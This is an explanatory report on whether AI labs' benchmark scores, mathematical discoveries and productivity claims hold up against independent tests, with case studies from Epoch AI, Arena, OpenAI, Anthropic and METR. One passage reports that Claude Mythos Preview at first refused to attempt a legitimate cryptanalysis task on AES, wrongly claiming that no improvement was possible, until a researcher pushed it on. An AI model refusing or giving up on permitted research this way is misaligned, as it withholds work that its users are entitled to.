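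## How announced scores compare with independent tests

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark on any model a lab has released, though they can't check its reported pretraining loss. On simple tests, these reruns have usually confirmed the labs' own scores. Most of the misleading announcements reported real results, but the results came from a model or setting that customers couldn't use, or were shown beside rivals' scores that weren't comparable.

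### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own test result for the best model it had tested from each of eight labs. The models were released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
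| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column comes from a z-test, which divides each difference by the standard error of Epoch AI's score:

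z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and none of the eight differences came close to either value. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare and found no evidence that labs had raised their scores by majority voting.

This comparison rules out large exaggerations but not small ones. The standard error for Claude Opus 4.1 was 3.2 points, so the test would have flagged its score only if Anthropic had overstated it by more than six points. The threshold was almost four points even for Grok 4, which has the smallest standard error, so every lab could have added three points to its true score without being flagged.

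Labs' own scores may run slightly high. Six of the seven scores that labs reported themselves were above Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. Mistral is not among the seven because it had not published a GPQA score, and Epoch AI instead used an outside tester's figure that the company had endorsed. If a published score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of seven would be higher about one time in 16. A lab could produce a difference of this size without dishonesty by trying several effort settings and publishing the best result.

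The standard error is also too large for this comparison, because the labs and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions. Comparing results question by question would be a stricter test, but labs seldom publish their results for each question.

The comparison also doesn't show whether announced scores are reliable on long tasks, where the harness affects results far more. Coding scores have some independent support, because Vals AI measured the same 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified that Anthropic had reported.

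Chan, an AI safety researcher who works on evaluations, wrote in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024) that labs' specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, but their headline claims are often misleading.

### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. The next-best model had scored about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result of around 10%.

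An article carried by BusinessGhana gives possible reasons why OpenAI's announced FrontierMath score differed from the independent result. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or let the model think for longer. OpenAI might also have tested a different set of problems, because FrontierMath had grown from 180 problems to 290 between the two tests.

The extra problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were still in the larger set and o3 had failed all 110 new problems, those 45 answers would have given it 15.5%. Epoch AI's result corresponds to about 29 correct answers, so the released model must have missed at least about 16 problems that the announced one had solved.

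The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released compute tier was smaller than the version it had tested. The foundation reports in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* that the released model did significantly worse on its reasoning tests too. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the production model for cost, speed and practical use, which could lead to different benchmark results.

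OpenAI had partly disclosed the settings. At the December launch, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". The announcement also included a second, much lower score, which matched Epoch AI's later result. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI had also announced two scores for o3-mini, one of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI got 11% from o3-mini at high effort. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher level of performance from the model.

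The 25% was therefore probably a real result, but for a system that nobody could buy. It was reasonable evidence of what OpenAI could do in December 2024, but it was two and a half times the score of the product that went on sale the following April. Both scores also predate Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath, so neither belongs on a chart with scores from late 2026.

The announcement had a second problem, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The Decoder reports that this became known only on the day OpenAI unveiled o3. Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the funding. Epoch AI asked for permission before it introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, and got it shortly before the o3 launch. Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems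 didn't know that the sponsor was an AI company. In January, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Glazer said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

The released model's later score of only 10% is some evidence against the worst suspicion, that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions it owned. A model trained on them should have memorised many of them and scored higher. OpenAI could still have benefited from its access in a subtler way, such as by learning which kinds of mathematics to train on.

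### Llama 4 and the private variants on Arena

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is a clearer case of a company promoting one model and delivering another. According to BusinessGhana, Meta admitted that month that its advertised benchmark scores came from a different version than the one it gave developers. Meta denied artificially boosting the results, but Forlini writes that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them.

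Epoch AI's GPQA comparison would not have exposed this. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest positive difference of the eight models, 2.8 points, but that was well within the margin of error. Also, a version tuned to please Arena voters would not necessarily be better at science questions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also showed how much testing had preceded the launch. The researchers studied data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they also sampled live contests and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic labs. Another 16 Meta variants were on the image leaderboard.

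Publishing only the best of many variants inflates a score for the same reason as publishing the best of several effort settings. In symbols, if β̂₁ to β̂_N are the measured scores of N equally good variants,

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂₁]

whenever N is at least 2 and the scores contain any random error.

Singh and colleagues checked this on Arena. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, and four models from other companies or labs ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

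If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies of a model would on average score about 20 points above their true level. In March 2026, first-place Anthropic led fourth-place OpenAI by only 22 points. Luck affects top models less because their scores are based on many more votes, and Arena reduces the effect further by waiting for fresh votes after a release. The paper's simulations are a poorer guide to the size of the effect, because the paper gives the gain as roughly 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 variants in another.

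Some of the gain from testing variants is real. If a lab tries 27 models and releases the one people like best, its customers get a better-liked model. Meta's case was worse because it released a different version from the one that earned the score.

Private testing also gives a lab more of Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. They also trained models with different proportions of Arena data. Increasing the proportion from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks Arena's rankings, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. A lab could therefore climb the leaderboard a long way by training its models on the kinds of question that Arena's visitors ask.

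Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a smaller lab that competes on Arena and had complained to the organisers that its models appeared too rarely. That is a reason to be cautious about which complaints they chose to make, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

### GPT-6 Astra's changing launch page

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini compared archived copies of the page. Some of the figures changed again afterwards, and the last column below comes from a later copy.

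| Result | First published | Changed to | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
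| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The most damaging change was to Fable 5.1's mathematics score, which fell from 87.8% to 78%. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Anthropic's model doubled from about 10 points to 20. The test has 41 private problems, so the three figures for Fable 5.1 correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. They look like results from different runs or settings rather than typing errors, and OpenAI could have defended any of them as a measured score.

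OpenAI told Forlini that scores usually vary between runs and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of available performance. It also gave one specific and convincing reason for going back to 5.5% for Sol on ExploitBench: the 11.5% score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

Random variation is a less convincing explanation for the changes in hallucination rates. Astra's and Sol's rates both fell by two to three points in the same revision, and both later returned to exactly where they had been. This suggests a change in how OpenAI scored or ran the test. Readers can't check, because the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) leaves out even the number of test items, as Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out to Forlini. Halving Astra's rate could be luck if the test had 200 items, because that would mean only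 about four fewer errors, but not if it had 5,000 items, because that would mean 110 fewer.

Some changes favoured competitors. The Claude models' scores rose on HealthBench Professional, a medical test that OpenAI had run on them, and stayed higher. Five of the eight changes in the table had disappeared by the later copy. The remaining three were gains of 0.2 points for Astra and 1.5 and 1.9 points for Anthropic's models. The final page is therefore hard to see as an attempt to make competitors look worse, though OpenAI corrected the worst errors only after many people had seen them.

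OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before launch, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.9% on the live page. ARC Prize measured those scores at max and high reasoning effort, respectively, in the more favourable harness, so the change fits OpenAI's policy of reporting the best result at any effort. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* carried the draft's 98.6%, along with the earlier 57.7% on Terminal-Bench. Scores copied from launch-day news may therefore be ones the lab has since replaced.

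Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he wasn't surprised, because the checkpoint, settings and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. Reuel and Hardy were more critical, saying labs can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing".

Independent tests supported only some of OpenAI's claims. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, and ranked behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Astra did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis did confirm that Astra hallucinates less. Its measure of hallucination fell from 92% to 51%, while OpenAI's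 fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. The two tests evidently count different things, so although both show a drop, they give little indication of how often a user will meet a false answer.

The later copy of OpenAI's page calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, which gave the claim some independent support. But on the Intelligence Index, which is also respected, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. Live Science presents this result as contradicting OpenAI, though OpenAI's page includes it, but only in the tables further down.

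### How accurate scores can mislead

A lab can choose benchmarks that suit its model. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude on the other four, though he had no proof. More recently, OpenAI reported two long-context results for Astra from its own test, where Astra scored 96.3% and 100% and easily beat Sol. Artificial Analysis, however, found that Astra had got worse at reasoning over long documents. Both findings can be true if the tests require different skills.

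How a benchmark's makers select questions can also favour some models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that five particular models had failed. Those models started with artificially low scores. A new model of equal ability would appear to be an improvement because it would fail different questions.

A model's score on a benchmark depends partly on how the test is run. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and compared it with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompt used for GPT-4o but not that the other models were tested without it.

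Anthropic had given its own model an advantage two months earlier by comparing Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both models. Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that other researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4, but its table still exaggerated the evidence for Opus's lead. That lead may have been real, since Chan's own impression was that Opus was slightly better.

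Developers often copy rivals' published scores because doing so takes little work. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) used language models to examine a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers had taken some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. They had rerun the competing models under a single set-up in only eight, and eight included any test by a third party. A script checked that every quotation the language models relied on was in the reports, but no person checked the language models' judgments.

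When a lab reruns a rival's model, the comparison may not be fair, because the lab has little reason to work hard to get the best performance out of it. A low baseline makes an improvement look larger. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a team that tried to replicate seven papers on improving models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. The papers had significantly under-reported the original models' scores, and the team found no improvement once it used the higher scores that others had reported.

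Customers may not get the version that a lab tested, as happened with o3 and Llama 4. Smaller differences are routine. OpenAI says it evaluated Astra in a research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompt and tools differ. Users of open-weight models can also struggle to reproduce published scores. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined discussions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About half of the 12 discussions about benchmarks involved people who had this problem, often despite following the developer's recommended set-up. Twelve discussions are too few to show how common the problem is, and people whose results matched had no reason to post.

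Omission is the hardest practice to detect. The later copy of OpenAI's page has 40 rows of results for Astra, and 13 have no score from another company's model. In the other 27, Astra leads in 21, ties in one and trails in five. Some scores are missing for ordinary reasons, such as the test being internal or a safeguard blocking a rival model from answering. But readers can't tell from Astra's wins how the missing comparisons would have turned out.

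Labs can have a reason to understate, rather than exaggerate, results on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score can delay a launch. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of planning a biological attack. According to Chan, experts who used the model did better at all five stages, and the combined improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated each stage as a separate experiment, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. This correction is standard for unrelated experiments, but Chan argues that the stages were parts of a single task.

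### How many scores anyone has checked

Comparisons like Epoch AI's need a developer's score and an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark, and such pairs are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and sorted them by whether the model's developer or someone else had reported them. For 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from one party.

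For the 98.2% of scores reported by only one party, nobody has published a second measurement that could reveal a mistake. In many cases that party is an outside leaderboard that tested a model its developer never ran on that benchmark, so not all of these scores depend on a lab's word. Results from developers alone were most common for agentic benchmarks, which test long tasks with tools, at 15.1%, and for general benchmarks, at 12.5%. For safety benchmarks the figure was 0.8%.

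Reuel and colleagues could compare 181 groups of results reported by more than one organisation, and scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. All the gaps in Epoch AI's GPQA study were smaller than that, probably because GPQA Diamond leaves less room for differences in set-up than most benchmarks. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for sample size, so on a benchmark with 100 questions some of the disagreements will be due to chance.

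Finding out why two scores disagree requires the test settings, which developers almost never provide in a usable form. Reuel and colleagues checked for a few details needed to rerun a test, such as the temperature and maximum answer length. Across 180 pairings reported by both a developer and a third party, third parties provided 16.6% of these details on average, and developers provided 0.0%.

The labs' figure of zero may be slightly unfair. Much of the collection came from testing software that records its settings automatically, whereas labs tend to publish scores in blog posts and long documents, where a data-collection program can easily miss a setting in a footnote. But the third parties' 16.6% is also very low, and 96.5% of all the results lacked at least one of the basic details. Every agentic benchmark result also lacked both the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run.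 The choice of harness can change scores most on these benchmarks, and developers' own figures are most often the only ones available for them.

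## Claims of discoveries and productivity gains

Labs also cite mathematical proofs, scientific discoveries and faster work by their own staff as evidence of what their models can do. Outsiders cannot check these claims by rerunning a benchmark, and some kinds are easier to check than others.

| Claim | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| A proof written for a computer to check | Rerun the checker and read the statement of the theorem |
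| A counterexample or a working attack | Do the calculation or run the code |
| A long argument, or an attack too costly to run | Ask experts to read it, which can take weeks |
| A scientific discovery | Repeat the analysis and look for earlier work |
| A gain in staff productivity | Very little without access to the lab |

A correct result is weak evidence of a model's ability if someone had already published it or if people supplied the important ideas. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a result is correct, whether it is new, and how much people contributed.

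### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe the strong nuclear force and other forces, and the proof gives these equations a sound mathematical definition. It settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The other half, the "mass gap", requires showing that the theory predicts no massless particles.

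The written proof is 1,147 pages long. A second version consists of about a million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists declared itself satisfied on November 10, although its members did not claim to fully understand the written proof. They could accept the result because Lean had checked the logic, but people still had to judge whether the theorem in the code was the one OpenAI had announced.

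The committee's members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was initially slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

Peter Woit of Columbia University still considers the announcement misleading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) argues that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. He disputes what OpenAI can claim from the theorem, not the logic of its proof. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the official description, have been more favourable. Jaffe sits on the committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Neither fact establishes whether the proof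 meets the prize's conditions.

A similar mismatch affected OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different proofs. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but no computer had checked the argument in the paper.

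Lean can't check whether a proof credits earlier researchers. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the work it was built on. Tadeusz Balaban developed much of the method in the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. The result is new, but it is better evidence that AI can complete an enormous construction that others had partly worked out than that it can find a new approach. Witten believes that nobody has done comparable groundwork for the mass gap, so a proof of that half of the problem would be stronger evidence of originality.

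### An attack that anyone can run

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard when Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recovering a hidden transformation between two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that lets an attacker solve a problem of about half the size instead.

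The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to recover a key.

| Version of HAWK | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The attack cuts the work needed to break HAWK-256 by a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code takes about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anyone with such a machine can test this by generating a new key, running the code, signing a message with the recovered key and checking whether the official software accepts the signature. The attack is still far too slow to break the two larger versions, which were the ones proposed for real use.

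Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half. This is a loose summary, since the exponents in the table fall by 28% to 41%. HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size, which determines how hard a lattice problem the attacker has to solve. They withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic's announcement because a version large enough to be safe would have been too inefficient to compete. The withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack is correct, since the designers understood HAWK best and had a strong incentive to look for a mistake.

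The symmetry was new, but much of the work leading to it had already been done. Two Dutch-based cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that a symmetry of this kind would permit an attack. Van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. If that person had not seen Anthropic's work, human cryptographers were only days behind.

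An Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in lattices gave the model occasional advice, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. The model worked for about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

Anthropic published more detail about human involvement in a second result, on the widely used cipher AES. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened, seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. It had at first refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher replied that models tend to give up too early, later suggested seven rounds as the target, and over the next three days sent three more messages telling it to keep looking for something worth publishing. The messages contained no mathematics, but they set the target and kept the model working towards a publishable result. Anthropic's description of both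 results as achieved "mostly autonomously" is fair if it refers to the mathematics.

The AES result is also much harder to check. The attack would require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so Anthropic measured parts of the attack and estimated the total from them. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, took nearly a month to become confident in a method that the model had found in a week. Cryptography Engineering (2026) calls the result a modest improvement on a 2013 attack and says the speed-up might not hold up once the attack is worked out in full. It also says that this kind of checking will probably limit the pace of progress, because models are better at producing plausible results than genuine ones.

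### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Checking the proofs would not have exposed the error, because a correct proof may already have been published. A problem may stay on a list of open problems because its maintainer hasn't seen the solution. Finding an overlooked solution is useful, but it is evidence that a model can search the literature rather than prove theorems.

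AI can do more now than that episode suggests. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the result as the first AI proof that mathematics' top journal would probably have published if people had produced it alone. This time, OpenAI published comments from outside experts alongside the result. One of them, Bloom, gave "a moderated yes" when asked whether the proof had improved mathematicians' understanding.

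In July, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample simple enough for others to verify by calculation. OpenAI's October results included a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space a needle needs to turn around. They also included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had used to argue that certain problems have no fast solution. A few weeks earlier, the company had released work on 372 major mathematical problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. That number includes partial progress, so the models solved fewer than 372 problems.

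### Work that nobody had published

A literature search won't find unpublished work, so it can't prove that a result is new. Researchers now put drafts into the labs' own products, so the model may have had access to such work before producing the result.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on the Navier–Stokes equations when OpenAI announced its proof on September 8, 2026. OpenAI said its effort had begun only a week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Buckmaster's team had been entering its drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an account quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the model had looked at those sessions or trained on them. He says the company told him that the model had not looked up user data but did not answer his question about training. He stresses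 that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents had an early look at the work.

### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff have reported growing productivity gains from AI. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output. By October, staff using the strongest internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

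The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls that METR saw during an investigation at the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. If half of a project's time is spent on people's work and half on waiting for experiments to run, making the people 12 times faster makes the project only 1.8 times faster. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's own, very uncertain estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

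People asked about productivity may also report how much faster they work, which can exceed the gain in the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median reported gain was threefold for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week and truthfully report an enormous gain in speed, even though the dashboard would not have been worth building without AI. The answers about value may also be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

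Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions but can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, according to The Decoder. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, calculates that the increase still implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but in late 2025 Anthropic had found Claude's code somewhat worse than its staff's.

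### What METR's trials measured

METR's 2025 trial compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with measured completion times. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Without random assignment, developers would tend to use AI on the tasks that suited it, and a simple comparison would confuse the effect of AI with the choice of task.

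Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Yet the developers believed that AI had cut the time by roughly a fifth, so their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

The trial is good evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down, but it can't tell us how much to correct the 12-fold figure. Developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether that error stays in proportion as the gains grow, so dividing 12 by 1.5 to get 8 may not give the right answer. The trial also used tools from the first half of 2025, which were far weaker than Anthropic's internal models in October 2026.

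METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
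| Second trial, 47 newcomers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero effect. Even a 38% reduction in time, the best end of the returning developers' range, would mean working only 1.6 times as fast. But Becker and colleagues warn against taking the results at face value, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

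A productivity trial can greatly understate the gain from AI if developers withhold some tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take four and a half hours each and the other three take half an hour each. AI saves 34% of the total time, but if the developer withholds the three tasks that AI speeds up most, the measured saving will be only 10%.

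Timing had also become unreliable, because developers who ran several agents at once worked on other things while they waited. Becker and colleagues think the true gain was probably larger than they measured, but they can't tell by how much. Based on the second trial, AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but the gain could have been anywhere from modest to severalfold.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out. It also suggests that labs survey managers about the value of their teams' work instead of asking staff how much faster they feel. Managers' answers would still be opinions, but they would at least concern the work a team delivered.

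## Models that labs have built but not released

Scores for a lab's newest internal models would show how fast it is moving more directly than what staff or managers say, but labs seldom publish those scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of the company's programmers' output that marks when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when the model was released.

A constant delay between training and release does little harm to a trend. If every model comes out three months after the lab finishes it, the public chart has the right slope but shows each change of pace three months late. A changing delay is worse, because it alters the slope:

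public pace = internal pace × (1 − months added to the delay per month)

Suppose a lab that releases models two months after building them doubles its pace from 15 to 30 index points a year. Two months later, just as the faster progress would reach the public, the delay begins to grow, rising from two months to five over the next six months. The newest public model at the end of those six months is only three months more advanced than the one at the start, a gain of 7.5 points. That matches the old pace, so public releases don't show the acceleration until the delay stops growing. A shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, as in the earlier example of a lab that switches to monthly releases. Delays did change in 2026, as labs held back some models for safety work or government review.

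### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about internal models comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much AI contributed to any acceleration, and whether anything was likely to stop that acceleration soon.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and historical data on the efficiency of its pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz, it also provided staff surveys and figures on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The two Anthropic researchers METR considered best informed on the subject met with it frequently and helped with the analysis.

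Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The scores were therefore Anthropic's own measurements, which METR analysed but did not repeat. Earlier, in the spring, METR did have access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

The data covered three recent unreleased models, which METR knew only by codenames, and an older model from 2022 that Anthropic had never released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

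Outsiders already knew a little about Model 2 from Anthropic's August risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts the model's lead at 1.5 points on the company's capability index and notes a larger lead on a test of whether it could substitute for researchers. A single index can therefore understate an internal model's lead in the work that matters most for AI progress.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic eventually released to customers, is a variant of Model 3, as Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on November 9, six to fourteen weeks after finishing training Model 3. The early version of Model 3 in METR's data was better at AI research than the released one, so testing Mythos 5.2 would not fully measure the model that staff had been using in September.

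### Anthropic's own index

METR's main published evidence uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes the company's scores for its internal models. The two indexes use different units. Mythos 5.1 scores 172.5 on the AECI, while Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, scores 164 on Epoch AI's index.

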